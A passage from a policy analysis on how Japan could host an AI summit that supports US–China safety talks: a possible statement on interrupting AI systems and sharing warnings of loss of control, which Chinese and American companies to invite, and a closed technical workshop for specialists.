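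Japan could propose a sentence or two stating that people should be able to interrupt an advanced AI system, and that governments should warn each other when a serious loss of control might affect another country. The part about warnings would support the channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026, though they might still prefer to settle its terms between themselves. The statement would be too general to tell a developer how to build a reliable off switch. Its main value would be to give specialists from both countries official permission to work on the question.

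### Whether American and Chinese companies attend

A summit could not deal seriously with frontier models without the companies that build them. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent attended the Bletchley summit, and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul alongside OpenAI, Google and others. No Chinese company appears on either government's list of signatories to the Paris Call.

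Commercial opportunities would attract both American and Chinese companies to Japan, which wants foreign investment and has a large market for industrial AI. The Chinese companies would also gain from being seen to meet the same safety standards as their American competitors. But Beijing could easily discourage them from attending while the dispute lasts, and so could Japan if it used the summit to promote an AI supply chain led by Japan and the United States.

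American companies would worry about helping competitors, especially the Chinese firms that US agencies have accused of copying their models. They would not give those firms' staff details of how they protect their models, and the US government might object if they did. The companies could still discuss less sensitive subjects, such as how to classify incidents or what a developer should do in the first hours after losing control of a model.

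The Cabinet Office has left open how many foreign companies Japan should invite. Publishing one set of criteria for all companies, such as having developed a model above a certain level of capability, would let Beijing see that Japan was treating Chinese companies like American ones, and Washington see that Japan was not inviting every Chinese company that wanted to promote its products.

### A closed technical meeting alongside the summit

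Japan might help US–China safety talks most by setting aside a day or two for a private meeting of specialists. A summit would give Chinese experts an official reason to travel, as UN meetings in Geneva do. It would also bring the right people from American companies and safety institutes to the same city, so the extra meeting would cost little.

Beijing would be more comfortable if a university or an international scientific group invited the specialists. Japan's AI Safety Institute should not run the meeting or keep the notes, because it has ties to the defence ministry. China would also want a real part in the discussion, unlike at the Bletchley summit, where it joined the general session but missed the talks on testing.

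Washington would want assurances that its experts would not reveal dangerous methods. The organisers could agree in advance on what to exclude, as Singer has suggested. They could then focus the talks on how testers decide that a model is dangerous and how quickly a developer should report an accident. The Paris Call similarly limits publication to findings that are not sensitive.

Tying the workshop to the summit carries a risk, because if China boycotted the summit, its specialists would probably have to miss the workshop too. Beijing might not notice a small independent workshop. Japan could reduce the risk by asking Switzerland to host a first technical meeting alongside its 2027 summit. If that went well, the same group could meet again in Japan. By then, the Chinese participants would know the organisers and could better judge whether the trip was worthwhile.
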